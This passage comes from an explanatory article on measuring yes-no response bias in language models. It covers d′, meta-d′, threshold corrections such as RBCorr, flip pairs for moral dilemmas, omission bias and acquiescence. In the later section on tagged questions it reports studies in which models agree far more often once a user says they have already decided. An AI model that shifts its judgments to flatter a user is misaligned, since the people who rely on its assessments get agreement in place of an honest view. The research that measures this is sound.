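Unequal variances alone can't explain that change, because d′ would then have moved in proportion to c. The difference in c was 2.20 between the two warnings and 1.40 between the first warning and no warning, yet the difference in d′ was slightly smaller between the two warnings (37%). The warning about the first answer therefore seems to have changed how well GPT-5 did the task, as well as how cautiously it answered.

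In a separate experiment on the same tasks, the models also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. A model that is good at a task can usually tell its right answers from its wrong ones more easily, so raw measures of confidence favour models with a high d′. Servajean and Servajean therefore used meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce the same confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ shows how much of the information behind the answers is also reflected in the ratings.

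The ratios of meta-d′ to d′ ranged from 0.65 to 0.90. On the missing "the" task, GPT-5's meta-d′ was 2.35 and Mistral's was 0.86, but their ratios were much closer, at 0.83 and 0.69. Most of GPT-5's advantage in meta-d′ therefore came from being better at the task. Because every ratio was below 1, an ROC curve drawn from such confidence ratings would understate how well the answers discriminate.

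Meta-d′ needs a question with two possible answers, so Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, replaced the ratio with a measure based on information theory in a revised study of open-ended questions.

### Subtracting a lean from the probabilities

Researchers who can see a model's answer probabilities can also move its criterion after it has answered. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) replaced the question with "N/A", a placeholder or nothing, and averaged the probabilities that the model gave each answer. Any preference for one answer must then come from the prompt and the model, not the question, so they divided the probabilities for real questions by these averages.

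Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, estimated the lean from real questions instead. For a yes-no test, their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model every question and record the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No", combining the versions with and without a leading space.
2. Draw a small calibration set at random, with as many questions whose right answer is yes as questions whose right answer is no.
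3. Average the log-probability of "Yes" over this set, and do the same for "No".
4. Subtract each average from the matching log-probability on all the other questions, and take whichever answer is now higher.

This changes the threshold so that the model answers yes when its log-odds of yes are above their average in the calibration set. In the earlier grammar example, the log-odds are 3 for correct sentences and 2 for incorrect ones, so without the correction the model answers yes to everything. Subtracting the average of 2.5 gives +0.5 and −0.5, which makes every answer right.

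The calibration set needs equal numbers of correct and incorrect sentences. If 80% of its sentences had been correct, the average would have been 2.8, and the corrected model would have leaned towards no. Balancing the set requires knowing the right answers first, which is a serious obstacle for questions about values. Forcing a model to say yes half the time could also remove a real opinion along with the response bias.

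The correction doesn't change how the model ranks the questions, so AUC stays the same and we can predict how much accuracy the correction will recover. Bhatt and Ivanova measured a model's lean on yes-no questions as the distance between its yes-rate and one half. This distance and the accuracy together give d′ before the correction. If the variances are equal, the correction should raise accuracy to Φ(d′/2). The table shows the results for the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

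| | Accuracy before | Lean before | d′ before | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, arithmetic | 74.2% | 0.20 | 1.70 | 80% | 86.6% |
| Base, reading | 59.0% | 0.41 | at least 2.2 | at least 86% | 87.9% |
| Base, properties of things | 79.0% | 0.19 | 2.23 | 87% | 87.0% |
| Base, everyday situations | 65.9% | 0.31 | 1.42 | 76% | 72.5% |
| Instruction-trained, arithmetic | 78.8% | 0.16 | 1.95 | 83% | 84.6% |
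| Instruction-trained, reading | 86.6% | 0.13 | 3.38 | 95% | 88.7% |
| Instruction-trained, properties of things | 86.3% | 0.04 | 2.22 | 87% | 86.3% |
| Instruction-trained, everyday situations | 75.0% | 0.12 | 1.46 | 77% | 75.5% |

The d′ values and predicted accuracies are calculated from the published figures. Five of the eight predictions are within about two points of the measured accuracy. The worst prediction is for the instruction-trained model on reading, which had made almost no false alarms, so its d′ depended on about two answers out of 600. Unequal variances could also cause such an error. So could different biases toward yes or no across the 12 kinds of reading question, because no single threshold can remove them all.

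Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 open models with up to 70 billion parameters on ten sets of questions. The correction reduced the lean in nearly every case, and accuracy rose or stayed about the same. A calibration set of 100 questions was usually enough. The smaller Gemma and Llama models gained the most. The correction made almost no difference on multiple-choice questions with four options, because the models already had little lean on them.

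Content-free calibration worked less well than RBCorr. It raised the base model's accuracy on reading by 11.8 points, compared with 28.9 for RBCorr, and lowered accuracy by 10 to 14 points on most of the four-option questions. A model's answer to an empty question is apparently a poor guide to its bias on real questions.

The corrections rarely worked outside the setting where they were estimated. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer to a new setting as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in lean. Transfers between sets of questions succeeded in 22% of cases, and transfers between models or between prompts in 10%. The 80% standard is strict when the original gain was tiny, but on average, a correction taken from another model or prompt left accuracy unchanged and made the lean slightly worse.

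*Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) similarly found that probes for whether a question was answerable could rank items well within a scenario and still need a different threshold for new scenarios.

Fitting a new threshold may take very few labels. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested JEV, the model that returns probabilities instead of text, on detecting misbehaviour by AI systems. A threshold fitted on ten labelled items raised its median F1 from 0.71 to 0.79, while a correction that estimated the base rate without labels lowered the median F1. On items with human-checked labels, however, the original threshold did as well as a new one.

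### When there is something to recover

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied an extreme case of saturation. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model said yes to all of them, though only half were valid. Its answers therefore didn't distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones, but its log-odds of yes tended to be higher for the valid ones, with an AUC of 0.89. That corresponds to a d′ of 1.7, which allows an accuracy of about 80% with an unbiased criterion.

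Villuri and colleagues raised accuracy from 50% to 81% with a single new threshold, which they had fitted on arguments with a different logical structure from the ones they tested. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The examples shifted the scores to centre on the threshold and largely preserved their order.

Changing the threshold would not have helped the Apertus base model with negated statements. It also gave nearly the same answer every time, but its log-odds of "True" tended to be higher for false statements than for true ones. Only a probe could rank the true statements above the false ones, and the model needed more training before its answers reflected that ranking.

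No correction can produce good answers from scores that barely separate true statements from false ones. Villuri and colleagues also described a series of moves on a grid and asked whether a stated end point was right. On long paths, the AUC was 0.54 for the answer probabilities and 0.58 for a probe, where 0.5 is chance.

A researcher can't tell these cases apart from a column of identical answers, but usually can from the probabilities and sometimes can from confidence ratings. In Laubrock's pilot work, the four commercial models each labeled at most 16% of the AI-written chat messages as AI. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings still ranked the messages with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of the AI-written ones.

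GPT-5.4-mini's ratings had an AUC of 0.20 to 0.34. Reversing its answers would have improved its score on these messages only if its errors ran in one direction. The reversal could also fail on another kind of text, as the rule learned from news failed on the chats.

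## Moral dilemmas and agreement questions: models that say "no" to both versions

Correcting a model's threshold requires questions with known answers, but moral dilemmas have no answer that everyone accepts. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example based on a study of chatbots' moral advice. Someone on an important call must decide whether to stay on it or leave to help a roommate who has run into serious trouble.

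No one can calculate d′ for a moral dilemma, because H and F depend on which answers are right, and people disagree about that. Suppose a model says yes 20% of the time to "Should I do it?" and 10% of the time to "Should I refrain?" If acting is right, H = 0.20, F = 0.10 and d′ = +0.44. If refraining is right, the two rates swap and d′ = −0.44. The criterion c is +1.06 either way, because its formula adds the two z scores. So a researcher who asks both questions can measure response bias without an answer key.

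### Two questions in place of an answer key

These two questions form a flip pair, like those that Dong and colleagues used for tools. Call the share of answers that support a course of action p₊ when yes expresses support and p₋ when no does. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, combines them as follows:

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias = p₊ − p₋

Stance and bias both run from −1 to +1. In the example, the model says yes to "Should I do it?" 20% of the time, so p₊ = 0.20. It says no to "Should I refrain?" 90% of the time, which also supports acting, so p₋ = 0.90. Its stance is 0.20 + 0.90 − 1 = +0.10, and its bias is 0.20 − 0.90 = −0.70. The model is close to undecided about the act but leans heavily towards answering "no". A researcher who asked only the first question would report that the model opposes the act 80% of the time.

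Huang warns that the answers must be paired by the course of action they support. The stance is one yes-rate minus the other (0.20 − 0.10), and the bias is their sum minus 1. A respondent with no bias therefore says yes to exactly half the questions in a set of flip pairs, whatever its values.

The stance still contains some bias. A lean towards "no" that lowers the log-odds of yes by the same amount in both wordings cancels exactly only if support is also averaged in log-odds. In the example, the odds of supporting the act are 0.25 in one wording and 9 in the other. Their geometric mean is 1.5, or 60% support, which would give a stance of +0.20 without the lean, so the lean has halved the stance without changing its sign.

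The measured bias also depends on how firm the model's view is. A lean of 2 in log-odds towards "no" gives a bias of −0.76 on a dilemma where the model is otherwise undecided. If the model would otherwise support the act 99% of the time, the same lean gives a bias of only −0.07. A small average bias may therefore mean only that the model had firm views on the questions.

Both formulas also assume that the two questions are opposites. Answering no to both "Should I go?" and "Should I stay?" is inconsistent if one course must be better, but it makes sense for someone who thinks neither is required. The formulas would count that opinion as response bias.

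### Preferring inaction and preferring "no"

People often judge harm that results from doing nothing less severely than harm that results from an act. Psychologists call this omission bias. In a yes-no test it is easy to confuse with a preference for "no", because "no" is usually the answer that leaves things as they are. These three invented models give the same answers to the usual question:

| | No to "Should I act?" | No to "Should I refrain?" | Stance on acting | Bias |
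|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers inaction | 80% | 20% | −0.60 | 0 |
| Prefers the word "no" | 80% | 80% | 0 | −0.60 |
| Prefers both | 80% | 50% | −0.30 | −0.30 |

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found both preferences in chatbots. They asked models either to advise someone or to answer as a study participant would, and compared the answers with people's.

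| Study | People | Material | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 285 | 22 dilemmas | Models favoured inaction more than people did |
| 2 | 474 | Reworded dilemmas | Same result, and most models leaned towards "no" |
| 3 | 491 | Everyday dilemmas from Reddit | Both results again |
| 4 | Models only | Versions of Llama 3.1 | Only the chat-tuned version showed both preferences |

Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, identifies the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Thirteen of the 22 dilemmas in the first study were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide or report unethical practices. In these, the models favoured inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought, and in these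 the models were more altruistic than people.

The second study showed that the models' advice also depended on which course of action the question named. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, identifies GPT-4o as the exception to the tendency to answer "no".

For the third study, Cheung and colleagues adapted posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. According to 404 Media, the average gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. If the gap is the difference in support for the same behaviour, the model with the largest gap has a bias of about −0.34 and would say yes to about 33% of the questions, whereas a consistent respondent would say yes to 50%.

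404 Media describes the two wordings as asking whether someone is in the wrong for doing something, or for not doing it. Someone could reasonably answer no to both, because either choice may be forgivable. But people showed only a small gap between the two wordings on the same material, so they mostly treated the questions as opposites. The questions alone are therefore unlikely to explain the models' larger gaps.

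The models strongly preferred inaction in questions about helping others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. Overall, they chose the altruistic option about 75% of the time and inaction about 75% of the time, which suggests that their preferences for altruism and inaction were similarly strong. The two preferences roughly cancelled out when altruism required action, so a test with only those questions would have made the models look much like people.

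### What chat training does

In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, one tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version's answers strongly favored inaction and "no". Maier told Dolan that efforts to make the model behave well as a chatbot had "induced the biases".

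That reading is reasonable, but evidence from one model family is limited. A pretrained model that answered almost at random would also show no bias and no preference for inaction, so the absence of both is not enough to show better judgment. Chat training also does not always increase response bias. In Bhatt and Ivanova's tests, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B leaned more towards one answer than the instruction-trained version did.

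### Dilemmas with labelled options

Some researchers avoid yes-or-no answers by labelling the two courses of action "Case 1" and "Case 2", but a model can also be biased towards one label. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found this problem in an earlier study by Takemoto, who had asked models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare.

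Takemoto's program distributed the options unevenly between the labels. Choosing "Case 1" saved the larger group in 75% of the scenarios that compared numbers of people, and the pets in 75% of those that compared people with pets. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to value both large groups and pets. The choice between passengers and pedestrians was even less balanced, because passengers always had one label and pedestrians the other.

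When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 7B almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed. When they then balanced the scenarios and tested more models, one version of OLMo chose "Case 2" 99% of the time, and most of its apparent moral preferences were close to zero.

Llama 3.1 70B did better, but only 12.6% of its choices stayed the same across all 16 versions of the prompt. This is a strict standard, which random guessing would meet about 0.003% of the time. The model was also much more consistent on some subjects than others. For each variation of the prompt, Oh and Demberg compared three answers, one to the original prompt and one to the variation under each kind of label. They counted any disagreement among the three, which random answers would produce 75% of the time. The average disagreement rate was 16%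 when the groups differed only in species, 22% when they differed in number and 70% when they differed in gender.

Oh and Demberg conclude that the models can't reason reliably about such dilemmas. This model's answers about gender were indeed little better than guesses, but it fairly consistently preferred to save people over pets and more lives over fewer. The models also did well with every prompt when one option killed people and the other spared them, so they could follow the instructions, and the format mattered most when the choice was close.

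### Agreeing with whatever the question suggests

Survey researchers have long worried about the opposite bias, acquiescence, which is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for the effect in people. Because models learn from human writing, we might expect them to show the same bias.

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked for acquiescence in nine models, mostly versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. They rewrote 176 survey questions so that each suggested an answer and had yes and no as the options. For example, a question about whether the United States was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak became "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now".

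The models didn't consistently shift towards yes. But all nine changed their answers significantly when the researchers added typos or scrambled letters, although earlier studies had found that such errors don't affect people's answers. A shift after rewording is therefore weak evidence of acquiescence unless it is larger than the shift a typo causes.

Braun suspected that the wording had obscured the effect, because a yes to "wouldn't you agree" doesn't always clearly mean agreement. He tested five models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-Small-24B, gemma-2-27b, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o) on more than 37,975 question variants in English, German and Polish, all about legal documents. A neutral question might ask whether a contract clause was valid (option A) or void (option B). The other wordings asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was, whether it didn't agree ("don't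 you agree") and whether it disagreed.

In English, changing the neutral question to a plain yes-no question increased answers equivalent to option B by 31% to 203%. These percentages depend on how rare such answers were with the neutral question. Gemma's 144% increase affected 17% of all its answers, while GPT-4o's 70% increase affected 26%.

Braun concluded that the models leaned towards "no" in English, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. But the results for the disagree wording suggest the opposite. In that wording, "no" means that the clause is valid (answer A), so a preference for "no" should have increased the share of A answers compared with the neutral question. That share fell in all five models, for example from 86% to 41% in Llama 3.1 8B. Braun had compared the number of "no" answers with the number of B answers to the neutral question, even though "no" meant A in this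 wording.

Both wordings therefore moved the models towards option B, which a preference for one word can't explain. The neutral question may have had a bias of its own, because Braun always named option A first.

The "agree" and "disagree" questions form a flip pair, so they can be compared without the neutral question. The percentages, stances and biases below are calculated from Braun's counts for 3,394 English items.

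| | Yes to "Do you agree?" | Yes to "Do you disagree?" | Stance on option A | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | +0.08 | +0.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 42% | 78% | −0.37 | +0.20 |
| gemma-2-27b | 75% | 53% | +0.23 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | −0.54 | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −0.15 | −0.02 |

On this measure, four of the five models lean towards yes in English and GPT-4o has almost no lean. Braun found no clear pattern in the other two languages, but by the same calculation all five models lean towards yes in Polish, from +0.07 for Gemma to +0.62 for Llama 3.3 70B. In German the results are mixed, from −0.15 to +0.34.

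These figures show that the choice of comparison can reverse the apparent direction of a response bias. They do not establish human-like acquiescence either, because the word "disagree" may have confused some models and Braun tested only one prompt for each wording.

### The direction depends on the model and the wording

Studies from 2026 have found biases towards both "yes" and "no". Hasan and colleagues tested reasoning about "probably" and "might", and found that some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no". Huang asked ten recent models whether they approved of or opposed a course of action in twenty moral dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of −0.91, which means it said "yes" to fewer than 5% of the questions. GPT-5.4-mini reached +0.19 at one of its reasoning settings.

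Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job to take. He asked about each of the two options separately, in three wordings. One asked "Is Luna the better choice?" without mentioning the other name, one gave both names first, and one asked "Should I go with Luna?" These are the shares of yes answers for the average model and a selection of others:

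| | One option named | Both named | "Should I go with…?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 91% | 56% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 58% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84% | 79% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61% | 39% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 32% | 72% |
| Grok 4.7 | 35% | 18% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 4% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| Average of all models | 48% | 31% | 71% |

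A model that always chose one of the two names as better would say yes half the time. On that assumption, the first column gives a bias of +0.82 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and −0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Claude figure is close to Huang's, though the questions were quite different. Models from the same company can lean in opposite directions, as the two Gemini models do.

But in some wordings, saying yes to one option rules out the other more strongly than in others. Saying yes to both "Should I go with Luna?" and "Should I go with Willow?" is reasonable if both names are good. When each question names both options, saying no both times may mean that the model considers them equally good. Parikh also grouped refusals with "no". A person checked 47 of the longer replies that began with "no" and judged 24 of them to be refusals or "it depends".

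### Asking for agreement

Parikh mainly wanted to know whether models agree more when the user asks them to confirm a choice. He replaced the neutral question with "Luna is the better choice, right?" or "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" Subtracting the answers to the neutral question cancels any fixed preference for yes or for one of the names.

When the question named one option, adding "right?" lowered agreement by 7.1 percentage points on average. It lowered agreement significantly in 35 models and raised it significantly in 8. The tag tended to lower agreement more in newer models. Among OpenAI's models, the effect went from +4 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo to −28 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Among Anthropic's, it went from +7 for Claude 3 Haiku to −39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

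The older pattern was partly a habit of answering yes to tagged questions. When Parikh replaced the answers yes and no with letters, the tag's effect fell from +24 to +6 points in Phi-4 and from +16 to 0 in Qwen-2.5-72B. The newer models' resistance mostly remained, and 48 of the 49 models that had clearly agreed less under the tag still did so with letters.

This resistance depends on the wording and is not a general reluctance to agree with users. "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. Compared with the neutral question, GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less often when the user added "right?" but 48 points more often when the user had already decided. "Maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?" in 103 models, by an average of 27.3 points across the panel. Some of that gap may arise because "maybe" weakens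 the claim, which makes it easier to accept for both names.

The size of the tag's effect also depends on the neutral question. The tag lowered agreement by 1.4 points when the wording named both options and by 17.0 points when it asked whether to go with one. Models agreed with the neutral question more often in the second case, which left more room for agreement to fall. Comparing "maybe?" with "right?" avoids this problem because neither is a neutral question.

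Parikh also followed four open models through their training. Before post-training, none clearly agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?", but afterwards all four did, by 10 to 28 points. This fits Cheung and colleagues' finding that chat training can make answers depend on wording, though none of the four learned to resist the confident tag as recent commercial models do.

### Questions worded in reverse

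A common way to control for acquiescence is to word some statements in reverse, so that a respondent who agrees with everything gets a neutral overall score. This applies the idea of a flip pair to a whole questionnaire. It works only if the reversed statement asks for the same judgment as the original, and adding a negation can change that judgment.

Survey researchers see the same effect in people, who may respond differently to a proposal to forbid something than to a proposal not to allow it. Models can also have trouble with negation itself. "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it not correct that…?" ask for the same judgment, but the second can sound like an invitation to say yes. Hasan and colleagues found that accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between negated and plain questions. They also cite Elkins and Chun's audit of ethical questions, in which open models endorsed prohibited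 actions 77% of the time when the prompt contained a simple negation.

If a model ignores the negation, a flip pair will wrongly report that it has no opinion. Suppose that it supports an act 80% of the time and reads "Should I not do it?" as "Should I do it?" It then says yes to both questions 80% of the time, for a stance of 0 and a bias of +0.60. If it supports another act only 20% of the time, the same mistake produces a bias of −0.60. Saying "no" to both versions can therefore have several causes, which predict different answers elsewhere:

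| Why the model says "no" to both | What to expect on other questions |
|---|---|
| It prefers the word "no" | "No" to both versions of most close dilemmas |
| It ignores the negation | Yes to both versions when it favours the act |
| It thinks neither course is required | Yes to both when asked whether each is acceptable |

Researchers can reduce the problem by naming the opposite act instead of adding "not", as in "Should I leave?" and "Should I stay?" Several reversals, like the three that Dong and colleagues used, are better than one because a single awkward wording then matters less.

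Pairs with an undisputed answer, such as "Should I keep feeding my dog?" and "Should I stop feeding my dog?", are also useful. Even a strong lean towards "no" should rarely change a model's answer when it has a firm view. If a model says "no" to both, it has probably misread one question, and its answers to reversed dilemmas are unlikely to reveal its stance.
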